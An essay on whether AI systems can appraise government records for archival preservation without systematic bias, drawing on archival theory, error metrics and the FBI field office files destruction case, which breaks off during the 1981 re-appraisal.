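# Delegating Judgments of Future Historical Significance to AI Systems

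## What archivists decide, and why machines are being asked to help

Archival appraisal means judging which records have enough lasting value for an archive to keep permanently. Governments produce far more records than any archive keeps, so somebody has to decide now what people will need to know in thirty or a hundred years, and most of the rest is discarded. This is difficult because historical significance, the importance that later people give to an event or a record, may differ from its importance at the time. Archives and government departments have tried out software for parts of this work for about a decade, and they are now trying AI systems. Whether an AI system can make the judgment without systematic bias (error that recurs for the same kinds of records, people or subjects) depends first on which part of the work it takes over.

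### The life of a record

A government record begins when an official writes or receives something in the course of public business, such as an email, a spreadsheet or the minutes of a meeting. Not everything on an official's computer qualifies. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) is the federal archive of the United States. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, typing a question into a chatbot does not by itself create a federal record, but relying on the answer in a decision may create one.

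A retention schedule then determines what happens to the records. It is an approved list of classes of records that sets how long to keep each class and what to do with it afterwards. NARA's *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) describes how a schedule is made. The agency that holds the records drafts it and proposes what to do with each class. A NARA appraiser reviews the proposal, sometimes meeting the staff and looking at samples, and other NARA units comment. If the agency wants to destroy records that no earlier schedule covered, NARA publishes a notice and the public has 45 days to object. The Archivist of the United States, who heads NARA, then approves the schedule, without which the agency may not legally destroy any records. A simple schedule usually takes up to six months and a complex one can take more than a year. Once the schedule is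 approved, the agency keeps each record for the set period, then destroys it if it is temporary or transfers it to NARA if it is permanent.

In the United States, then, records are appraised by class, so nobody has to judge the value of each email. The schedule can also cover records that do not yet exist.

In the United Kingdom, government departments select their own records for preservation. The National Archives' *Records collection policy* sets the criteria, which cover government policy, decision-making, and the state's dealings with citizens and with the physical environment. The Keeper of Public Records, who runs the archive, supervises. Each department turns the criteria into its own selection lists. The tax authority, HMRC, selects records of high-profile cases that affect large numbers of people or change policy, and leaves out material that staff circulated for information only.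 *AI Insights*, government guidance from November 2025, recommends a first review five to ten years after a record is created, to remove what the department no longer needs. A second review identifies records of historical value, which must reach the archive before they are 20 years old. At the environment department, Defra (2022), a team of 15 handled all of this work. Departments destroy most of what they do not select, but some of it may go elsewhere, such as to a regimental museum.

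Appraisal, selection and disposal are different tasks. Appraisal is judging which records have lasting value, as when HMRC decides that high-profile tax cases do. Selection is going through the case files and picking out the high-profile ones, and disposal is deleting the others. (NARA's wider term, "disposition", also covers sending records to the archive.) Software that carries out disposal under a schedule repeats a judgment that people have already made. Software that selects has to apply such a judgment to individual files, which can be hard to classify, and software that appraises has to make the judgment itself.

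In principle archivists prefer to appraise records in groups, and The National Archives' *Introduction to the Digital Appraisal, Selection and Sensitivity Review Maturity Assessment Tool* (2025) recommends doing so at the highest level that makes sense. It gives the example of the Home Office, whose staff choose between two kinds of online workspace, one of which keeps its contents for 15 years by default because the archive may want them. Staff therefore make much of the decision when they create the workspace, based on how important the work seems then. This approach doesn't help with older shared drives, where folder names often give so little context that reviewers have to open the files.

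### How much there is to judge

Archives keep only a small share of government records. UK departments selected between 2 and 5 percent of their material in past transfers of paper, according to *Alexa, is this a historical record?*, a paper from the UK's National Archives by Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues. In the United States, the share is around 3 percent of all records created, according to NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal* (2020).

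Kuppili Venkata and colleagues also cite the best-known estimate of the volume of the UK government's digital records, an informal one from the team behind a 2017 Cabinet Office review. The team estimated that the government had 16 billion emails and 3 billion documents, about 5 petabytes (5,000 terabytes), and was adding some 9 billion documents a year.

Newer figures cover single departments or other countries. UKAuthority's *Cabinet Office applies algorithm for data disposal* reports that the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, held 305 million digital objects in 2018-19 and 634 million three years later. The total fell slightly to 630 million after the department began using an algorithm to delete objects. IDM's *National Archives under threat from ‘Digital Deluge’* reports that Australian agencies held 51 terabytes of digital records in 2013 and over 314,000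 in 2022, with around 93 percent not yet sorted for keeping or destruction. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* gives a figure of 1,028,246 terabytes for 2025, more than double the year before. Agencies supply these numbers themselves, and better counting may explain part of the doubling in one year.

Archives receive a tiny amount by comparison. The largest single digital transfer that the UK's National Archives has received, the records of the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry, came to just over half a million records and 1.1 terabytes, according to the archive's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026).

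The rest is too much for people to read. In the Cabinet Office's *Conquering the Digital Heap* (2023), David Canning, the department's head of digital records, describes a collection of 11 million files that would have taken one person 59 years to review, or 59 people one year at a cost of over £2 million. A government could afford that, but this was only one collection in one department. The Cabinet Office puts the limit for one reviewer at about 200,000 documents a year. At that rate, the 3 billion documents in the informal estimate would take one person 15,000 years, not counting email.

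The National Archives now treats it as widely accepted that digital appraisal and selection will be feasible only with machine assistance. Archivists and officials interviewed for *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study from Loughborough and Oxford universities, repeatedly made the same point, citing the volume of records. However, using figures from 2020, Kuppili Venkata and colleagues noted that most departments could still manage by hand, because the records then falling due came from the 1990s, when much office work still ended up on paper. A department with few digital records can meet the National Archives' standard of good practice without AI if it documents its reasons for deciding against it.

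### Why not keep everything?

The argument for keeping everything is that storage is cheap, future significance is hard to predict, and destroyed records cannot be recovered. An archive that kept everything would lose nothing through bad judgment or biased selection. The Cabinet Office's *Better Information for Better Government* (2017) accepted much of this argument. It said that keeping everything would free officials from filing and give analysts a rich body of data, and it found no operational reason to stop departments from hoarding files, as they had already done for years. NARA's Capstone approach does something similar on a small scale, retaining the entire email accounts of certain senior officials.

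AI search strengthens the argument against selection. The old objection to keeping a mass of unsorted records was that nobody could find anything in it. A system that reads all the records and answers questions in plain language would seem to remove that objection, and *Sifting the Digital Heap* describes users who already expect conversational answers and syntheses drawn from several collections. On this view, archivists selected records only because shelves were full and catalogues were poor.

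The Cabinet Office rejected the idea mainly on legal grounds. Data protection law forbids holding personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and a government's complete email is full of personal data. This is the strongest of the replies inside the UK and the EU, but the law does not cover files without personal data, and a legislature could change it. The law also accepts archiving in the public interest as a legitimate purpose. Somebody presumably has to judge a file worth archiving before claiming that purpose for it, though, so selection would still be necessary.

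The continuing cost is a less stable objection to keeping everything. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues point out that growth in volume cancels out the falling price of storage, and storage is only part of the cost. Archivists must also check that files still open and convert them when formats become obsolete. Conversion can go wrong. Melendez (2026), in *History depends on records that weren't built to last*, reports that careless handling appears to explain the garbled emails in the US Justice Department's release of material on Jeffrey Epstein. The largest expense may be sensitivity review, the check for anything too private or secret to publish. If the Cabinet Office had kept all 11 million files, staff would still have had to review them before transfer, so keeping them would only have postponed the cost. This argument holds only as long as people do the reviewing. The UK's Foreign Office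 already has a service that flags passages exempt from release, and each improvement in such tools weakens the financial case for selecting records instead of keeping them all.

The environmental reply is weaker. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues cite work by Pendergrass and colleagues on the harm done by the equipment that digital preservation needs. The harm is real, but without a figure per terabyte, an archive cannot use this argument to decide how much to keep. Running a language model over billions of emails to delete most of them also uses energy.

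The last objection to keeping everything is the burden on users. If nobody selects records at the start, the archive or its readers must sift through them later, and NARA adds that every extra record makes the relevant one harder to find. AI search answers this objection well. Search also selects, since it determines what a reader sees, but a reader can repeat a bad search years later with a better tool. Access remains a problem, though. Melendez describes archives that still require a visit in person, when they grant access at all, because medical bills and private messages sit in the same inboxes as the files a historian wants. A public search system could cover only what somebody had cleared for release, so it would still depend on sensitivity review.

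The law and the cost of review therefore rule out keeping everything at present. But the best argument for keeping everything still holds, which is that a file destroyed by mistake can't be recovered, whereas storing an unneeded one adds a small cost every year. So any system that takes part in selection ought to lean towards keeping files.

### Ranking, proposing, deciding

In the lightest form of delegation, the system ranks or groups records and a person makes every decision. Project Kestrel, described in Government Digital Service's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026), works this way. Its prototype, Cuckoo, groups emails by content so that a records specialist can review groups instead of single messages. Real government email was too sensitive to experiment on, so the team tested Cuckoo on artificial emails generated by a language model. *AI Insights*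 describes ranking whole folders or accounts by importance as still largely experimental. Even ranking affects the outcome, because a reviewer who only has time for the top tenth of a list won't see the rest.

A system can go one step further and propose decisions for a person to approve. *Automated Digital Document Review* describes how the Cabinet Office has done this. The software scores each file against a weighted list of words and phrases that tend to mark either valuable documents or rubbish. An email containing "admin", "stuff" and "template", and no terms that suggest value, goes on the deletion list. An archivist tests the results, adjusts the terms and reruns the search if necessary. The department's records officer then gives permission by email, and an operator runs the deletion. On 22 July 2022 the department destroyed 1,663,180 files in this way, and nobody can recover them.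 People had approved a set of rules and a sample of its results. Reading all the files would have taken one reviewer about eight years, and the department had cleared the method for use only three weeks earlier.

At the far end, the system decides and records are destroyed without further approval. Something close to this already exists for disposal: NARA allows software to delete records automatically when their retention period ends. People judged the value of those records when they approved the retention schedule, so the software only applies the dates. But if another system assigns records to their classes, and its label starts a retention period that ends in automatic deletion, that system has in effect made the decision, even if nobody meant to delegate it. UK departments have experimented with classifiers that label files automatically in Microsoft's office software, although *AI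 Insights* reported no known mature use in government.

### Measuring the errors

How much to delegate depends on how often the system is wrong. Accuracy, the most familiar measure of this, is close to useless for archives. In an invented example that shows why, three systems sort the same 1,000 records, 30 of which deserve keeping.

| | Records picked out | Of these, worth keeping | Worth keeping but lost | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
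|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 97.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 40 | 24 | 6 | 97.8% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| System C | 100 | 29 | 1 | 92.8% | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. System A marks all 1,000 records for disposal, and 970 of them are worthless. Its accuracy is therefore 97 percent, even though it destroys all 30 valuable records.

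The other measures concern the records worth keeping. Recall is the share of those records that the system selects. System B selects 24 of 30, so its recall is 0.80. The six it misses are false negatives, records worth keeping that it marks for disposal. Precision is the share of the selected records that are worth keeping. For System B this is 24 of 40, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, and it stays low if either is low. System B's F1 score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.80 / 1.40, or about 0.69.

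System C loses only one record but keeps 71 that nobody needs, and most archives would surely choose it. Yet it has the lowest accuracy, below even the system that destroyed everything. It also scores well below System B on F1, because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. An archive that can accept some surplus records should look at recall first.

The trap is not confined to invented examples. The Cabinet Office requires that its tool wrongly mark for deletion less than 1 percent of the files it reviews. But for the file types that the tool treats as likely rubbish, the department's own estimate is that between zero and 1 percent have value. A system that deleted every one of those files could pass. Among the types it treats as likely to matter, about 15 percent or more are valuable. There the limit does bite, though at 15 percent it would still allow the loss of roughly one valuable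 file in fifteen. The department reports accuracy of at least 99.4 percent, against about 99 percent for human reviewers, and neither figure reveals how many of the valuable files survived. (Both the Cabinet Office and *AI Insights* call a valuable file marked for deletion a "false positive", because their systems hunt for rubbish. It is the same error as a false negative here.)

Recall is also hard to check. For very large collections, the usual advice is to test 1,000 files chosen at random. If half a percent of the collection has value, that sample will contain about five valuable files, and one mistake among them will change the measured recall by 20 percentage points.

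## Archivists' theories of what makes a record worth keeping

Calculating a system's recall or precision requires first deciding which records are worth keeping. Archivists have disagreed about that for a century, and a system that does well by one of their standards can do badly by another. Some would leave the decision to the office that made the records. Others would base it on what researchers will want, what mattered to people at the time, which parts of society lack documents, or what the people described in the files think is worth keeping.

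### Leaving it to the office

Hilary Jenkinson worked at the Public Record Office, the forerunner of the UK's National Archives. He wrote his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) in response to the paper left by the First World War, which by one estimate equalled everything the office already held. He argued that archivists should not choose which records to keep. In his view, the office that made the records may destroy what it no longer needs, and the archivist looks after whatever it passes on.

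Hohmann (2016), in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness*, argues that officials write documents to get business done, without posterity in mind. The documents are therefore impartial in the limited sense that they are a by-product of the business, though officials may still lie in them. Any piece of business also leaves traces in many documents, which make full sense only together. Someone who picks out a few for historians breaks up the set and mixes a personal opinion into the evidence.

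Jenkinson also doubted that anyone could choose well. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) quotes him as saying that no scholarship or experience would let a person pick with certainty what future historians will find most useful. He expected historians, if consulted, to favour their own research. He did give office staff a test, the Golden Rule, which was that if an accident wiped them all out, a successor should be able to carry on the work from the papers. Staff had to apply it with only the needs of their business in mind, not those of history.

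The obvious problem is that offices sometimes have good reason to destroy evidence of what they did. Hans Booms, who ran the German Federal Archives, found that many officials were timid and would rather destroy anything they had been involved in, while many others wanted to keep everything. Steinwall (1986), in *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case*, draws a similar lesson from a lawsuit over FBI files that the US archive had let the bureau destroy, based on the bureau's own descriptions of them. Jenkinson's answer was that later ages might deplore such destruction but could not call it illegitimate or say that it affected the status of the remaining archives. This answer is weak because even if each surviving document is impartial in his sense, the collection is not if the awkward ones have gone. Hohmann defends him better by treating his theory as incomplete rather than wrong, since Jenkinson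 showed that every selection loses something. Jenkinson admitted that he had no suggestions for reconciling selection with impartiality.

### Value to researchers

Between 1930 and 1952 the US federal government produced seven times as many records as in all its earlier history. Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, concluded that archivists had to choose which records to keep, and should do so mainly for later users. His bulletin *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956) supplied the terms archivists still use. Evidential value is a record's value as proof of how an agency was organised and worked. Informational value comes from what the record contains about the people, places and events the agency dealt with. A passenger list, for example, has mainly informational value, because it can help someone trace a family but shows little about the agency that filed it.

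The argument for evidential value is that an accountable government owes the public proof of what it did, and that its staff need the precedents. Schellenberg thought archivists could agree on this even when nobody could name a likely reader. Such evidence need not take much paper. The Office of Price Administration, which ran wartime price controls and rationing, documented its main programmes in less than 1 percent of its records.

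Informational value is harder to judge. In the chapter *Informational Values*, Schellenberg proposed that an archivist ask first whether the same information exists elsewhere in as complete and usable a form, then whether the records hold it in a concentrated and readable form, and only then whether it is important. The first two questions rest on facts an archivist can check, but he wrote that the third lies in "the realm of the imponderable". In judging importance, he put the government's needs first, followed by those of scholars and the public. Steinwall blames this order for archivists' readiness to side with the agencies.

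Gerald Ham, the state archivist of Wisconsin, complained in *The Archival Edge* (1974) that an archivist who follows researchers is "nothing more than a weathervane moved by the changing winds of historiography". Schellenberg's advice bears this out. He rated punchcards and tapes lower because reading them took expensive equipment. He thought outside scholars were unlikely to have the money to analyse statistical forms that an agency had not fully exploited itself. He wanted records of recent social and economic life kept mainly where conditions were abnormal. Within a generation, many historians had turned to studying the lives of ordinary people in large groups, and computers had made the punchcards and forms far cheaper to analyse.

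Schellenberg held that appraisal standards could never be exact, and he wanted archives to judge differently from one another so that one might preserve what another discarded. This makes it less likely that every archive will discard the same valuable record, but it doesn't make any archive's judgment more accurate.

Other archivists judged records by their use. Mark Greene, an American archivist, argued in *The Surest Proof* (1998) that use is the best evidence of value, and that archives with limited money should be guided by it. But readers can only use what an archive has kept, so an archive that follows demand will tend to keep more of the kinds of records it already holds. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that an event's significance can depend on things that happen later, and past demand may be a poor guide to the value of records about such events.

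A defender of Greene can reply that the alternative to poor evidence is mere opinion. Asking researchers is not obviously better. Russell observes in *The Manx Peril* that archivists want research communities to agree on which records will be useful now and in the future. Booms worked with advisory boards for twenty years and found it virtually impossible to get any large number of historians to agree.

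### The values of the time

Booms thought that studying a record could not reveal its value, because people give it that value. Archivists judge records by the values of their own society, usually without noticing. German archivists of the 1920s to 1940s relied on intuition, and according to Booms, the principles that seemed self-evident to them were the political values of the ruling class. At a conference in Berlin in March 1991, he heard a more recent example from a Dresden archivist. In the year and a half since communist rule collapsed, she said, many records she had once considered important had come to seem unimportant, and vice versa.

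In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage* (1972), Booms proposed judging records by the values of the society that produced them. A team of archivists would study what people published over a period of five to twenty years and work out which events and developments they thought important, leaving out any whose importance hindsight showed to be exaggerated. An advisory council drawn from fields such as science, business and the media would discuss the resulting "documentation plan", and the archive would publish it if possible. Archivists would then keep the files that best documented the events in the plan. Booms argued, partly on democratic grounds, that because public opinion gives a government its legitimacy, it can also legitimise the choice of what to preserve. He added that archivists who rely on present-day values, which may soon look inadequate, cannot recover the files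 they destroy.

No archive in western Europe adopted the plan. Büttner, a colleague at the Federal Archives, objected in 1989 that nobody could harmonise the values of a whole society. *Uberlieferungsbildung*, Booms's 1991 return to the subject, reports that East German archivists, who had attacked him for years, had finished a plan of the same kind in 1984, given it another name and classified it. They had no free press to study, so they filled the plan with party slogans. For the late 1980s, they planned to keep records proving that socialism had reached its highest stage, although the economy was heading for ruin. They admitted to Booms that they had never used the plan to appraise files.

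Booms replied to Büttner that he had wanted a list of events, not of values. By 1991 he had reduced the plan to a chronicle of important dates, to be read with a history of which office did what. This is more workable, but even in a democracy, published opinion is still the opinion of people who get published. Booms also made an exception to his own rule. For East German records he recommended the standards of a present-day democracy, because he thought nobody can adopt a value system so different from their own. The exception is sensible, but it means somebody has to decide which past societies' values to follow, and the theory provides no way to do so.

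### Documenting the rest of society

Ham wanted archivists to give the future a representative record of human experience, and he thought they were doing it badly. He cited the historian Howard Zinn's charge that American archives favoured government, business and the military over the poor. Even familiar subjects had gaps. None of the archival guides in Wisconsin mentioned brewing, although Milwaukee is famous for its beer.

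Ham attributed much of this to archivists waiting for records to come to them. He said his own institution's collections on the civil rights and anti-war movements of the 1960s would probably not exist if its staff had not contacted the organisations before they dissolved. Where records were missing altogether, he wanted archivists to create some through interviews, photographs and surveys.

In *Who Controls the Past* (1986), Helen Samuels, the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed "documentation strategies", in which archivists, record creators and users decide together what documentation an activity or a region needs and arrange for its preservation. She later began appraisals by studying what an institution does, and dismissed forecasts of research use as subjective guesses.

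Jenkinson's theory implies an objection to all this, since a record created for posterity is no longer impartial. A perhaps more damaging objection is that there is no agreed list of what a representative record should represent. Booms warned that documents gathered around one event, such as the moon landing in Samuels's example, can be used to answer only the questions the collectors had in mind. Abraham (1991), in *Collection Policy or Documentation Strategy*, suspected that the method differed from an ordinary collecting policy more in appearance than in fact. But Ham's case against waiting still holds, because an archive that takes what arrives is also making a selection, and it favours organisations that last long enough to keep files.

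In *Documentation Strategy*, his comment on a lecture Samuels gave in 1991, the Canadian archivist Terry Cook credited her with the most important North American contribution to the appraisal debate. That same year, the National Archives of Canada introduced macroappraisal, the method associated with Cook. An archivist using it first works out which functions of government matter most to society, which offices carry them out, and where citizens deal with those offices and can affect the result, and only then turns to the records. Starting with functions is practical because a government has far fewer of them than files. It also follows reasoning close to Booms's, that a society reveals what it considers important through the tasks it gives its institutions.

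Critics replied that this only moves the problem. Tschan quotes Luciana Duranti's objection that the method assumes "good provenance equals good content", meaning that an important office must produce important records. Terry Eastwood asked what the offices were supposed to be important in relation to. Booms had argued in 1972 that the activities of government offices do not add up to a country's political life, and he wanted archivists to judge content regardless of which office it came from. By 1991 he was calling provenance the immutable foundation of appraisal, which he presented as a clarification, though it looks more like a change of mind. Cook held that archivists always bring a theory of social significance to the records, because records have no value in themselves. With macroappraisal, the theory is at least written down, so others can dispute it. That is a fair defence, but it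 does not answer Eastwood's question.

### The people records leave out

*What Is Past Is Prologue* (1997) quotes Jean-Pierre Wallot, a former National Archivist of Canada, who wanted archives to build "a living memory". Cook asked whose memory it would be, a question Hohmann repeats. *Archives, Records, and Power* (2002), by Joan Schwartz and Cook, argues that archivists have power over what a society can know about its past, and that an image of neutrality hides this power, even from the archivists. Verne Harris, a South African archivist, has described the surviving record as a sliver of what happened, shaped by whoever held power. Michelle Caswell, who co-founded a digital archive of South Asian American history, uses the term "symbolic annihilation" for what a community suffers when archives ignore or misrepresent it.

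The concern is about as old as Jenkinson's theory. *Reclaiming history* discusses his *Manual* alongside "The Negro Digs Up His Past", an essay from the same years in which the collector Arthur Schomburg treated collecting as recovery.

These writers all claim that the gaps in archives are not random. Poor people mostly appear there in files that officials, police officers and doctors wrote about them, and selecting more carefully from those files will not add their own accounts. Caswell and Marika Cifor therefore argued in 2016 that archivists have duties of care towards the people records describe, as well as those who make and use the records. In practice this means giving affected communities a say in what an archive keeps.

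This view is incomplete as a guide to selection. An archivist who can keep three files in a hundred still has to pick them, and if every choice is an exercise of power, so is that one. Members of a community also disagree, and somebody has to decide who speaks for it. Hohmann worries that trying to represent everyone in all their diversity could leave archivists paralysed. These critics would probably answer that they never promised a neutral rule. Since archivists cannot avoid choosing, they can at least record who chose and why, and let more people take part.

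### What a machine could learn from

Jenkinson's theory suggests the simplest training data for an AI system, namely what the office's own staff filed and what they threw away. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2016 experiment in which classifiers learned to reproduce experts' decisions about which emails had business value. But staff who keep everything by default, as many in UK departments have done for years, leave few choices to learn from. And once staff know that their filing trains a system that selects records for the archive, they are thinking about posterity, which Jenkinson ruled out. The Golden Rule might make a better target. An archive could remove the files that a system would discard and test whether a newcomer, human or machine, can still do the office's work from the rest.

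Usage counts are just as easy to set as a target, since they are already numbers, but they combine very different kinds of use. Schellenberg described almost 19,000 cubic feet of papers on the transfer of public land to settlers. The archive kept them mainly as proof of title, genealogists used them heavily, and scholars seldom used them to study the settlement of the West. A system trained on requests would learn to favour family history. Greene might accept that in an archive that exists to serve families, but an archive with another purpose would have to weight the counts, and choosing the weights would require a judgment of value.

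In macroappraisal, people map an organization's functions and record which ones matter. An AI system then only has to identify which function each record belongs to, and a person can check its answers. This gives the system a clear task but leaves the hard part of appraisal to people. If they overlook an office, for example, the mistake will affect every record that office produced.

Booms's approach is more practical now than in 1972 because software can read decades of newspapers and speeches, which no team of archivists could do, and rank events by the attention they received. However, a general language model has also read much of what people wrote afterwards, so its rankings of events from 1985 include hindsight. Restricting a system to texts from the period would solve this problem, but with a press like East Germany's, the system would learn official slogans rather than what people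 thought was important.

Only part of Schellenberg's list of values can be written as a target for software. Software can find duplicates and compare a file with other sources, which covers much of his first test, and it can check some aspects of form. Importance is harder to specify. NARA's *appraisal policy* names three broad kinds of permanent record: those that document the rights of citizens, the actions of federal officials and the national experience. The policy acknowledges that many records may fit these headings, so it adds criteria to narrow them. A language model given such a list will return a verdict on every file, which makes the list look more decisive than it is. Schellenberg also considered complete consistency both impossible and undesirable. If many archives adopted the same model, their decisions would have the uniformity he warned against.

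Ham's goal of a representative record applies to a whole collection, so it can't serve as a target for judging single files. Whether another file about brewing is worth keeping, for example, depends on how many such files the archive already has. Once people have written a list of subjects, a system could measure how well the collection covers them and flag the gaps. If nobody ever made records on a subject, however, the system could not fill that gap by selection.

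Caswell and others want affected communities to keep a say in which records are kept. A model can be trained on a community's past judgments, but letting it decide takes away the community's say and fixes its opinion at the date of the training data. No set of labels can replace the community's authority, because that authority is a rule about who decides.

### One rejected claim, four verdicts

In an invented case, a woman applies for a disability benefit. Her file contains the application form, a letter from her doctor, a note in which a caseworker doubts her account, and a letter refusing the claim. She does not appeal.

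Jenkinson would let the benefit office decide whether to keep the file. The office may destroy it once the deadlines for appeals and audits have passed, because a successor could then run the office without it.

Schellenberg thought that a file about one person was valuable on its own only if the person was important, but that files about a class of people could be valuable together. He approved of how archivists handled the records of the Farm Security Administration, which made loans to poor farmers during the Depression. They kept 3 percent of the case files by saving all those from typical counties in 134 farming areas. If archivists treated disability claims the same way, the survival of the woman's file would depend on which county she lived in, and the refusal of her claim would not affect it.

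A caseworker's recorded doubts would make a difference under macroappraisal. Deciding who receives a disability benefit is a function that brings citizens into direct contact with the state and leaves officials some discretion. A refusal that records a caseworker's doubts is better evidence of how the policy worked in practice than a routine approval is. An archivist following Cook would have good grounds to keep such a file, or at least a generous selection of files like it.

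Caswell's approach would mean asking the people concerned. Disability groups might want the file kept as evidence of how the state treated claimants. The woman might want it destroyed, since it combines her medical history with a stranger's suspicions, or she might want to add her own account. An archivist can use the theory to identify whom to consult, but not to determine what they will say or whose wish should prevail.

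### Biased by which standard?

Systematic bias is a kind of departure from the right answer. The verdicts on the woman's file show that archivists disagree about what the right answer is.

Suppose, for example, that the benefit office closed 10,000 claims in a year and refused 2,000 of them. A system keeps a random 3 percent, which comes to 240 approved claims and 60 refused ones. Refusals make up a fifth of both the claims and the sample, so the system shows no bias against them by the standard of a representative record. Now suppose that the archive adopts a strict version of Cook's theory and decides that the 2,000 refusals are the files worth keeping. The same selection then has a recall of 3 percent, with 1,940 refusals as false negatives. By Jenkinson's standard, the system's mistake was instead to keep 300 files that the office had finished with.

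Even a sample that looks arbitrary can be biased. A German office administered health benefits for public employees, and Booms's method for its case files was to keep all those under names beginning with "La" from every fifth year. This saves a great deal of shelf space, but surnames vary with family origin, so the sample could miss some minorities almost entirely. An archivist who compared only the shares of approved and refused claims would not notice this omission.

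Under almost any of these theories, a system is at fault if it keeps three copies of one report and destroys the only copy of another that is just as useful. It is also at fault if it treats two otherwise identical files differently because one unknown claimant has a foreign surname. If the claimant were famous, the name could matter, at least to Schellenberg. An archive can test for such faults without deciding which theory is right. Beyond these cases, no one can say whether an AI system selects records without systematic bias until the archive specifies which standard it is using.

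Training a system on an archive's past decisions does not solve this problem, because the people who made them followed different theories in different decades. The Dresden archivist's choices from before and after 1989, for example, would teach a system opposite lessons. Simply asking a language model whether a file is historically significant does not help either, because the model would apply a standard that no archivist chose.

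## Records lost through past appraisal decisions

Archivists disagree about which records are worth keeping, but some past decisions look wrong by most of their standards. In the best-documented case, the US national archive let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) destroy files for three decades, though archivists had barely looked at them. An AI system trained on past decisions can learn to repeat such mistakes.

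An appraisal error occurs when someone with the authority to decide judges that records aren't worth keeping, and later needs show that they were. Records are also lost through accidents, such as a fire or a misplaced box, and through concealment, when people destroy a record because they know it matters.

FBI staff likely concealed some records. According to the National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1982), the secretary of FBI director J. Edgar Hoover destroyed papers in his office after he died in 1972. She maintained that they were private. L. Patrick Gray, his successor as acting director, destroyed two envelopes of documents from the White House safe of Howard Hunt, one of the organisers of the Watergate burglary. Steinwall describes a 1966 memo instructing agents to use a note marked "Do Not File" when requesting permission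 for illegal break-ins. Better appraisal would not have saved any of these papers, because nobody offered them to an archivist. But the bureau also destroyed far more files with the archive's approval.

### The FBI's field office files

The archive, now called NARA, first let the bureau destroy case files in 1945. The files dated from 1910 to 1938 and came from field offices that had closed, and an archivist had looked at 20 of them. In 1946, after seeing samples the bureau supplied, the archive gave it continuing permission to destroy closed case files from all its field offices. The bureau had explained that headquarters in Washington held either duplicates of these files or reports containing their substance.

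Steinwall found that archivists did not examine FBI files again until 1978. Hoover would not let outsiders see them, and the bureau turned archivists away even while they were preparing its retention plan in 1969. The archivists relied instead on the bureau's descriptions, earlier approvals and handbooks such as Schellenberg's.

For many years this did little harm, because the bureau destroyed few files. But by 1975, headquarters had 6.5 million files in 7,000 cabinets and was filling about one more a day. In 1975 and 1976 the archive agreed to let field offices destroy many closed files after ten years, and in 1977 it cut the period to five years for criminal cases.

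Thomas Wadlow, an official at the archive, testified that the bureau destroyed about 710,000 cubic feet of field office files between October 1976 and September 1978. A Senate moratorium covered part of that period, so most of the destruction probably happened after the moratorium ended in August 1977. Another official estimated that about 300,000 cubic feet remained in the field offices in 1979. If both figures are right, the bureau destroyed about 70 percent of the field offices' paper in two years.

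The loss came to light because outsiders had begun to read FBI files. In 1971 newspapers printed stories based on files stolen from an office in Media, Pennsylvania. A 1974 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act then gave the public a way to request others. The historian Harold Fruchtbaum found that field office files on Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the US had executed for spying, were richer than the headquarters files on the same case. Another writer, John Rosenberg, learned that the office in Mobile, Alabama, had destroyed files after he asked for them. The bureau blamed human error. Some of its agents complained to reporters that the destruction was hampering their work.

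The archive responded in 1978 by comparing 76 field office files with their headquarters counterparts. Archivists chose the categories, but FBI staff picked the files. The archivists concluded that headquarters had adequate summaries of everything likely to interest researchers. Historians, journalists and campaign groups sued the following June.

In *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster*, Judge Harold Greene agreed with the plaintiffs on almost every point and, on 10 January 1980, ordered the FBI to stop destroying files. The National Archives had argued that it could not collect every piece of unique information and had to identify a central core of lasting value. That principle is reasonable, and Greene did not ask the archive to keep everything. He objected that no archivist had independently checked what the files contained. Some archivists claimed they could appraise files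 without seeing even a sample, which he called "wholly incredible."

He also found that the field office files did not duplicate those at headquarters. Surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' exact words usually stayed in the field, and only summaries went to Washington. On a given subject, the field offices typically held four or five times as much paper as headquarters. Agents forwarded what they considered important for law enforcement. A historian studying how the bureau watched Martin Luther King would find summaries and conclusions at headquarters, but would need the field files to learn what methods the agents used and for how long.

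The case involved more than appraisal error. The bureau asked to destroy field office files within two months of the amended Freedom of Information Act taking effect, and some agents told reporters that it wanted to avoid embarrassment. Judge Greene thought officials more likely wanted to avoid the work of answering requests. He held that this motive had still biased their 1977 schedule towards destruction, and that the law did not allow them to act on it.

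On appeal in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster*, Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983) upheld the trial judge's findings about the field office files but agreed with him only in part about the 1977 schedule for headquarters. They also ruled that he could not order archivists to inspect tax returns, grand jury material or electronic surveillance records.

### Reading 18,000 files

Judge Greene had ordered the archive to write a new retention plan. A year later it had made almost no progress, so he called a hearing and set deadlines. The archive assigned a task force of 17 people, who faced about 25 million case files in 214 classes, such as bank robbery and espionage. The files were at headquarters, in 59 field offices and at 12 posts abroad.

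The task force read nearly 18,000 files, about a third at headquarters and most of the rest in seven field offices. At headquarters it aimed to read one file in 2,000 from each class, but that would have meant one file or none from a small class, so it read at least 35 from every class of 1,500 or more and generally between 5 and 20 from smaller ones. Within each class, it picked the first file at random and then took others at regular intervals so that the sample covered the whole period. To prevent tampering, the archivists showed FBI staff the list of files only on the morning of the reading and went with them to the shelves.

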